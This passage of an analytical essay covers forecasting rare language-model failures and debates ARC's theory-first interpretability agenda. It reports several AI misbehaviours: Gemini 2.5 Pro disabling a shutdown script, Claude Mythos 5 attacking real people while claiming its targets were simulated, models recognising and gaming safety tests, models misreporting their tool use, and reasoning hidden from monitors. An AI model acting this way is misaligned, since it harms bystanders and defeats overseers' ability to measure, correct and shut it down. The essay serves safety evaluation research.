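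OpenAI used the same arithmetic when it re-ran about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. With that many samples, a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

The bound applies to deployment only if the test requests are a random sample from the same distribution as users' requests and the model treats both in the same way. Ten thousand rewordings of one question might provide little more evidence than a single trial. The judge also has to detect every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

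### Forecasting the worst query

A test without failures is still informative, because some queries will have come closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Anthropic, uses these near misses to predict what would happen with far more queries.

For each query $x$ they first measure $Q(x)$, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to it, and convert this into a score:

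$$\psi(x) = -\ln\big(-\ln Q(x)\big).$$

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives an estimate of the riskiest query's score in a much larger set.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three families of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which makes the line straight in the tail. They chose it by analogy with how language models improve during training, so it is a plausible guess that needs to be confirmed on each new dataset.

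In terms of probabilities, the assumption means that the exponent shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a $Q(x)$ of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. For 10,000 queries the forecast exponent is about 2.67, or a probability of 1 in 460. For 100,000 queries the forecast probability is 1 in 60. For a million it is 1 in 15, which means that somebody is expected to send a query that produces a harmful answer one time in 15, even though the developer may not have seen any harmful answers in the test.

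To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest $Q(x)$ among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Usually $Q(x)$ was the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which they could compute from the model's token probabilities without sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

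Over all settings, that share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The tail method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. A curve fitted to all the scores mostly reflects typical queries, and the Gaussian estimate for a single ReLU unit had the same problem.

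A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer wants to know. The researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word from the dangerous instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts also correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. But the researchers had to draw at least 100 answers per query, and they suggest importance sampling to reduce that number.

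The tail method had a smaller advantage for misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power. In tests where no prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the tail method's forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

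The longest extrapolation in these experiments covered three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the longer extrapolation to work, since it only means following the line somewhat further, but nobody has checked. The slope also depends on just ten queries, so a different test set could give a noticeably different forecast.

The more serious limitation is that the larger set must come from the same distribution as the test, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers will adapt their queries to the model. Even if the distribution stays the same, this method misses a hidden trigger, as the single-query estimators do, because the riskiest ordinary queries contain no sign of it.

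### Forecasts checked against real traffic

The "deployments" in that work were larger samples of the same machine-written queries. OpenAI has since compared forecasts with what real users encountered. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) starts from ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, stripped of identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast.

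This table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
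| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast predicted the tripling in lies about tools almost exactly. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

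The simulation came closer than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in 8 of 11 cases. For changes of that size in disallowed content, across three releases, it also predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, were correct in 7 of 13. The method therefore seems most useful as a warning that the rate of a misbehaviour is about to change.

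These were not pure predictions, because Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release. They had registered a first set before the release. Afterwards they improved the simulation and froze a new set, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Once they had seen the outcomes, they also corrected errors in the figures for the rival methods.

Most of the large errors came from the simulator. Even when GPT-5.4 continued its own recent conversations in the simulator, some rates differed from those in real use. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked mattered less, at least over the few months between these releases.

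The method also works without private data, but less accurately. Forecasts based on public WildChat data were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic, so an outside auditor could make rough forecasts.

None of this covers very rare failures. Even the least common of the 20 kinds occurred about twice in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The lowest detectable rate is higher still for new kinds of misbehaviour. They audited about 700,000 real conversations after release, and the $3/n$ rule would give a bound of about 1 in 230,000 if the audit detected every case. But they assumed that an audit is certain to detect a new problem only after ten cases, and they allowed for up to ten new problems at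 once, which raised the bound to about 1 in 35,000.

They suggest estimating rarer failures with importance sampling that favours the conversations most likely to go wrong. This would combine realistic prompts with the estimators that already work for single queries, and it is probably the most promising next step for ordinary failures.

### What release decisions rest on

No public risk report or safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) from 2026 seems to base a decision to release a model on a tail estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words rather than numbers. It calls severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects the model's behaviour generally "very unlikely", and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". Support for the first claim includes experience with earlier models and an assessment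 of the current ones. A tail estimate would fit most naturally in the second claim, because expected harm is a probability multiplied by a severity.

The company's earlier *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) similarly judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then bases such ratings on "vibes", though he thinks this mostly leads to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low.

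OpenAI has the better forecasts, but in its own comparison of methods, it recommends simulated deployment for risks above a certain frequency and traditional tests for rare and severe ones. In at least one case, the company acted on a series of failures that had already happened, pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks and then turning the incidents into new tests.

Tail forecasts may be ready for decisions with lower stakes than a release. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed computing budget. One model needed more computing power per query, and the other could write many more queries. A wrong choice would only waste some of that computing power. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than two orders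 of magnitude, it was right 79% of the time.

### Models that suspect a test

All these estimates assume that a model acts in tests as it does in use, an assumption that is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

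In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the same figure. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

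A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting differently. But if suspicion does change its behavior, the $3/n$ rule shows how much the bound could weaken. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, suspects one in 96% of trials, and never suspects one in real use. Then only about 400 of 10,000 clean trials provide evidence about real use. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 400, which allows up to 7.5 million failures in a billion uses instead of 300,000. If the model suspected a test in every trial, the trials would set no bound on failures in real use.

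Nobody knows how far real models are from this extreme. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator examined the model's internal states. A judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the measured failure rates.

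A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse, so the correction to its measured rate of misbehaviour may need to go up or down. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief may be partly an excuse, since the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

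A developer could try to discard the trials in which the model suspects a test, but the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to identify them. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also suspect a test without writing that down. This could also make the judges in OpenAI's simulations less reliable, because they often use the model's reasoning to detect deception.

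Models are less likely to recognize more realistic tests as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as evaluations, but only 5.12% of those from simulated deployment and 5.38% of those from real conversations. In this comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations, and a capable one might notice that it did not write the earlier replies.

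Tasks with tools are harder to simulate realistically, because the simulator has to invent what a website or a code repository would have returned. OpenAI gave its simulator past tool results, the matching code and read-only access to some services. With these aids, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without them. A more capable model might still find differences that this judge missed. A scheming model could also wait to misbehave until it sees something that no old conversation contains, like the model that behaves well until 2032.

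Importance sampling and tail fitting both extrapolate from a model's behaviour in tests, so if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, they can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. They could still help if a deceptive model becomes gradually more likely to misbehave as a scenario becomes more convincing, because its riskiest test queries might reveal the trend before it misbehaves openly. This would be a version of ARC's hope that such a model occasionally fails to recognise a test, but no experiment has tested this approach on a model that was hiding its behaviour.

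An estimate computed from the weights would, in principle, avoid the problem. The developer would not run the model, so it would have no test to recognise, and the calculation would include how the model tells tests from real use. The developer would still have to choose a distribution of inputs that includes situations the model takes for real. If all the prompts looked like tests, even a perfect estimator would only measure how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. No such estimator exists for a model like Mythos 5.2, and ARC has not yet managed to explain a trained network with 432 parameters.

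## Theory-first and experiment-first routes to usable tools

Nobody can yet compute a large model's failure rate from its weights, so developers who want to monitor or test one today need other tools. Most of those tools existed before ARC, and two of the ideas behind them date from before the electronic computer.

### Where the working parts came from

The Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis published the Mahalanobis distance in 1936, after years of comparing groups of people by their body measurements. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues applied it to the activations of image classifiers to detect inputs unlike the training data. Linear probes date from 2016, when Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a small classifier on each layer of an image network to see what information the layer held.

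Importance sampling comes from nuclear physics. Around 1950, Herman Kahn and others at the RAND Corporation wanted to estimate how often a neutron gets through a thick shield, which happens too rarely to simulate directly. They simulated mostly the paths that get through and weighted the results to correct for this, as Angell and colleagues do with harmful answers. In 1951, Kahn and Theodore Harris also described copying promising runs and dividing each run's weight among its copies, which Liu and colleagues now do with half-written answers.

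Extreme value theory began as pure mathematics. In 1928, Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett worked out the three families of curves from which Jones and colleagues chose theirs. Activation steering, a much younger method, changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. Nishant Subramani and colleagues found such vectors by optimisation in 2022, and in 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues got them by subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another.

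The table also includes two techniques that ARC's researchers helped invent. "Problem statement" means people tested the technique on a task that ARC's plan posed.

| Technique | Origin | Use on language models | What ARC's plan contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based anomaly score | Mahalanobis, 1936; Lee and colleagues, 2018 | Detecting which rule a quirky model follows (Johnston and colleagues) | Problem statement |
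| Linear probe | Alain and Bengio, 2016 | Detecting misuse at Google and Anthropic (Kramár and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues) | Nothing |
| Importance sampling | Kahn and others, around 1950 | Estimating rare outputs (Wu and Hilton; Angell and colleagues) | Problem statement and a benchmark |
| Activation steering | Subramani and colleagues, 2022; Turner and colleagues, 2023 | Making a model refuse less, so that harmful answers are easier to sample (Angell and colleagues) | Nothing |
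| Extreme value theory | Fisher and Tippett, 1928 | Forecasting the riskiest query (Jones and colleagues) | Nothing |
| Probe for evidence of tampering | Roger and colleagues, 2023, with Christiano's help | Separating fake successes from real ones | Problem statement and part of the technique |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Wu and Hilton, 2024 | Estimating rare single-token outputs | Technique, problem statement and benchmark |

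ARC did not invent all of the problems it studies either. In ARC's 2022 proposal, Christiano writes that he first encountered backdoor detection in papers by Denain and Steinhardt and by Du, Jia and Song, and he expects the problem to be older still. He says his main contribution was a reason for people worried about catastrophic risk to care about it. He also expected many groups to work on such problems, mostly for reasons unrelated to ARC.

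So far, ARC's plan has supplied questions and tests more often than techniques, and none of its techniques has reached a deployed system. This is weaker evidence against theory than it seems, because any young programme would have few working tools to show, and ARC's dates only from 2022. Fisher and Tippett's work on extreme value theory was first used to forecast a language model's failures 97 years later. That use is a success for theory, but they had no plan for AI and could not have justified their work by it. The history supports patient mathematics in general, but it is little evidence about whether one particular mathematical plan will succeed.

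### The case for starting with theory

*Returning to ARC* explains why Christiano went back to ARC as executive director in August 2026. He sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Most current research tries to influence how models generalise, to prevent malicious behaviour, or to detect misalignment. He thinks these approaches could fail together because they share assumptions. For instance, if sufficiently capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, no adjustment to the training set-up will help. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises a November interview in which Christiano gave no single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

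If existing methods break down, the work done on them will have given researchers some extra time. Christiano expects this to be months or years, but he thinks emergencies will take up most of it and AI systems may still be poor at conceptual research. He would therefore like somebody to have done the hard thinking beforehand. He also doubts that watching the methods fail would teach researchers much, since he sees no conceptual difference between a model that hacks a website to score well on its task and one that tries to take over a government.

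Several of the objections that most trouble ARC support him. People thought of a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, and of a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can find in the weights, without running an experiment. No test on a present model would have revealed either one. A group that works only on failures it can already produce will tend to build tools for those failures.

Researchers can also use theory to recognize when they have failed. In January 2026 Hilton argued that researchers seeking a complete understanding of networks have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, and too much into partly understanding enormously complex ones. A loose standard lets an interpretability team stop once it has a plausible explanation of a network. ARC requires an estimate of the network's accuracy that is competitive with sampling, so it knows that it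 has not explained its 432-parameter model. In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton presented the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that would tie it directly to practical value.

ARC did not start with such a clear goal. In November 2025 it reported that its theoretical progress that year had been the fastest since 2022, and gave most of the credit to a new, more concrete goal of beating random sampling. Anyone can check with a computer whether a method meets that goal. Anomaly detection has no goal that can be checked this way, and its progress has not sped up.

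The last argument for theory is that it may produce methods that search cannot, such as an estimator that could handle the model whose trigger is a hash beginning with 100 zeros. ARC's results on random networks show that, in at least one setting, it is possible to beat sampling without running the network. The argument depends on whether this carries over to trained networks. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that, if ARC's bet fails, the failure would become clear within 6 to 12 months. Winer says ARC needs good toy examples of structure that training adds to a network, and he would take continued failure to find them as "a huge red flag".

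### The case for starting with experiments

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. Its main example is an audit at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers found a steering vector for test awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

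The vector repaired a broken test in time for a release decision, without anyone having to explain the network first, though it did not remove the problem entirely. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the field's years of work on them. Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

The team's working rule, drawn from such cases, is that researchers should choose a real goal, such as catching a scheming model, and then a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models where success would suggest progress toward that goal. They should try the methods that take the least effort first and stop to reconsider after about two weeks. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that two instructions had confused it, and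 told it that shutting down took priority. It then always complied, so they had no reason to examine the network's internals.

The team's strongest evidence may be its own experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it improved how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations for a given number of active features, but afterwards it could not say what the improvement was useful for. Proxy tasks were far more informative. For example, the team had predicted that probes built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but these probes mostly did not. The researchers concluded that autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for, but that other methods are better when there is a clear target, and they reduced their work on autoencoders.

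This should worry anyone who develops anomaly scores or tail estimates by improving an intermediate measure, such as the fit to ordinary activations.

Nanda and colleagues admit that a proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. They are also wary of toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models with deliberately constructed faults, and want projects that use them to show a more convincing link to a real goal. That link would be hard to show for ARC's random networks and for much of the evidence supporting stand-alone tools, including the quirky models, most of the implanted backdoors, and the only checks of tail estimates down to one in a billion. Google's and Anthropic's probes and OpenAI's simulated deployments easily meet the standard.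 An experiment-first researcher who applied it evenly would discount many of the experiments.

Other laboratories have moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's team, which had also aimed at full understanding, now focuses more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to, so monitors that read activations are more urgent. Demand for these monitors has grown independently of ARC's plan, and Anthropic will want them even if no one ever defines what counts as an explanation.

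### What a quick method cannot tell its user

The best reply to DeepMind came within days from Gao (2025), a researcher at OpenAI. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares quick methods to fixing software by changing settings until the fault goes away. The fix may hold for years or fail with the next update, and whoever made it can't know which. Someone who understands why a method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

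Anthropic's steering vector is an example of what he means. It raised the measured rate of misbehaviour from 0% to 8%, but the true rate might be higher, because the model may still have suspected some of the tests. There was also no guarantee that a similar vector would work on the next model. Similarly, a probe can detect sleeper agents almost perfectly without its user knowing which future models will lack the signal it depends on.

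Gao argues that the ambitious approach does provide feedback. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so researchers can measure progress by how strict a test their explanations pass. He points to a 2022 study that needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to account for one simple behaviour of a small language model. His team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models that it trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, though he guesses that the approach can be extended to existing models.

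A commenter on Gao's post objected that no person could ever be sure of such an explanation. To rule out a hidden structure that changes the answer, the person would need to take in every detail of the network, which has itself absorbed a great many details of the world. This is a bigger problem for Gao than for ARC, which stopped requiring in 2022 that people be able to understand its explanations, so they can be as large as the network. The commenter also argued that even approximate arguments about a network are difficult in practice because some parts compensate when others are removed, and this objection does apply to ARC.

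The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both, agrees with the pragmatists that research has to be grounded in actual behaviour and data, but finds something missing on each side. Christiano had already written in ARC's 2022 proposal that interpretability needs "downstream tasks" to show whether researchers are making progress, and he offered backdoor detection and his other test problems for that purpose. DeepMind's proxy tasks, three years later, are much the same idea. The camps still disagree about how long a research programme may go on without passing such a test. DeepMind allows a few weeks, with extensions. ARC has worked for four years, and over that time its practical tests have become smaller, moving from language models to networks with random weights.

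Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind think undirected science might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to pursue it. But they believe too many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work because it is more enjoyable, so their answer is meant for the next researcher to choose a project, not for everyone.

### What people close to ARC expect

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he puts the ambitious version's chance of success at about 0% and reports that his colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. Christiano currently gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance. ARC recommends Matolcsi's essays to readers in its own *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025).

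Despite his 0% estimate, Matolcsi sees "a decent chance" that the research will yield a practical technique as a by-product, much as interpretability research yielded sparse autoencoders. He compares ARC's work to building a bridge across the Atlantic. One team lays bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks, while the conceptual researchers are already planning the road in New York. Any by-product would presumably come from the work on tiny networks. By the time he left, ARC's daily work consisted largely of practical projects much like those of other interpretability groups, and he thinks people should judge its results by the same standards.

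His comparison with sparse autoencoders implies only a modest success. DeepMind invested heavily in them and then cut back the work, and in Johnston and colleagues' experiments, detectors that used them tended to fail in the same cases as simpler ones. A by-product like this would be worth having, but probably as one more tool among many.

Matolcsi has more hope for anomaly detection, while ARC has put its effort into tail-risk estimation. Matolcsi writes in *Low Probability Estimation* that anomaly detection will not solve the worst case but may produce techniques that add something to a larger portfolio of safety methods. He is pessimistic about tail-risk estimation as ARC pursues it. Winer lists anomaly detection as optional and says that it is mostly set aside for now.

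The evidence since then doesn't clearly favour either side. Matolcsi wrote before ARC had outperformed sampling on random networks, and the anomaly scores he hoped for have been unreliable outside arithmetic. But the estimators that now work on full-size models came from other groups and are much simpler than ARC's methods, which fits his preference for simpler tools.

Others justify the research by a goal between completing the full plan and finding a useful by-product by luck. The ARC researcher who answered Matolcsi relies mainly on such a goal, the formal framework for heuristic arguments, and expects it to be useful for the same reason that a complete understanding of networks would be. On this view, anomaly detection and tail-risk estimation are proofs of concept that ARC may revise. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but it offers little to someone who wants the two methods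 now, because the framework does not exist.

In a comment on Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), Dmitry Vaintrob said he would like to see a less ambitious and more collaborative programme to improve and test the assumptions people make when they analyse a model statistically. He saw new ideas for anomaly detection as a plausible side effect. Hilton called the comment probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations.

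### What a by-product has to beat

Matolcsi expects ARC's plan to produce useful tools even if it fails, but unlike some people, he does not think this is reason enough to support a plan one expects to fail. He calls research on a plan that is very unlikely to succeed, done in the hope of by-products, "somewhat useful, but suboptimal", and believes that ARC's own researchers would do something else if they shared his pessimism.

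Some arithmetic shows why. Let $V$ be the value of a working tool, $s$ the chance that a research programme produces it, and $c$ the share of its value that would be missing if the programme had never existed. The programme then deserves credit for

$$s \times c \times V.$$

The numbers that follow are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose a good detector is worth 100 units, spread evenly over the five years before something better replaces it. A team working on the full plan has a 20% chance of producing it as a by-product. This seems to be worth 20 units. But if another group would have built the same detector a year later, the team supplied only one year of the five, and the credit falls to 4 units. Here are some other cases:

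| What the team does (invented numbers) | Chance of a tool | Years ahead of others, out of 5 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the plan, and the by-product is of a familiar kind | 20% | 1 | 4 |
| Pursues the plan, and nobody else would have built the by-product | 20% | 5 | 20 |
| Works on the tool directly | 50% | 1 | 10 |
| Works on the tool directly, but the team are mathematicians with little practice at it | 25% | 1 | 5 |

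With these numbers, a by-product beats direct work by a practised team only if it is more than two and a half years ahead of everyone else. Such a lead is implausible for anomaly scores and probes, because the techniques are decades old or come from other laboratories, and several companies now want better ones. Christiano also expected other groups to work on these problems. An estimator that needs no example of the failure is more likely to have such a lead, since few others seem to be trying to build one. But it is also the hardest of these tools to build, so a 20% chance of getting it as a by-product would be a generous estimate.

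The fourth case matters because researchers have different skills. People who are good at proofs may lose little by staying with the plan, even if they expect it to fail. Nanda and colleagues similarly advise researchers to choose problems by comparative advantage.

The by-product also has to be large enough to change a decision. Suppose, again for illustration, that the full plan's success would be worth 1,000 units. Without by-products, the plan beats the 10 units from direct work if its chance of success is above 1%. Adding the 4 units from by-products lowers that threshold to 0.6%, so by-products should change the decision only for someone whose estimate lies between those two figures. Matolcsi's 0% is below that range, and his colleagues' 10% to 20% is far above it. If success were worth just 100 units, the thresholds would be 10% and 6%, and by-products might sway someone slightly more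 doubtful than Christiano.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its present size, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That estimate includes "other smaller paths to impact", and he does not say how much they contribute. If they contributed nothing, a 10% chance of success would have to account for the whole reduction of 0.4 percentage points, so success would have to cut the risk by 4 points.

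However, he sees a very good chance that existing methods could work in principle but that developers will apply them too poorly. In the discussion that followed, he called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. It is also an argument for working directly on monitors and estimators that developers can use now.

Anyone can use ARC's existing problem statements, rare-output benchmark and AlgZoo models, and could still do so if ARC closed. That work was worth doing, but a funder deciding about next year should likewise count only the tools and problems still to come.
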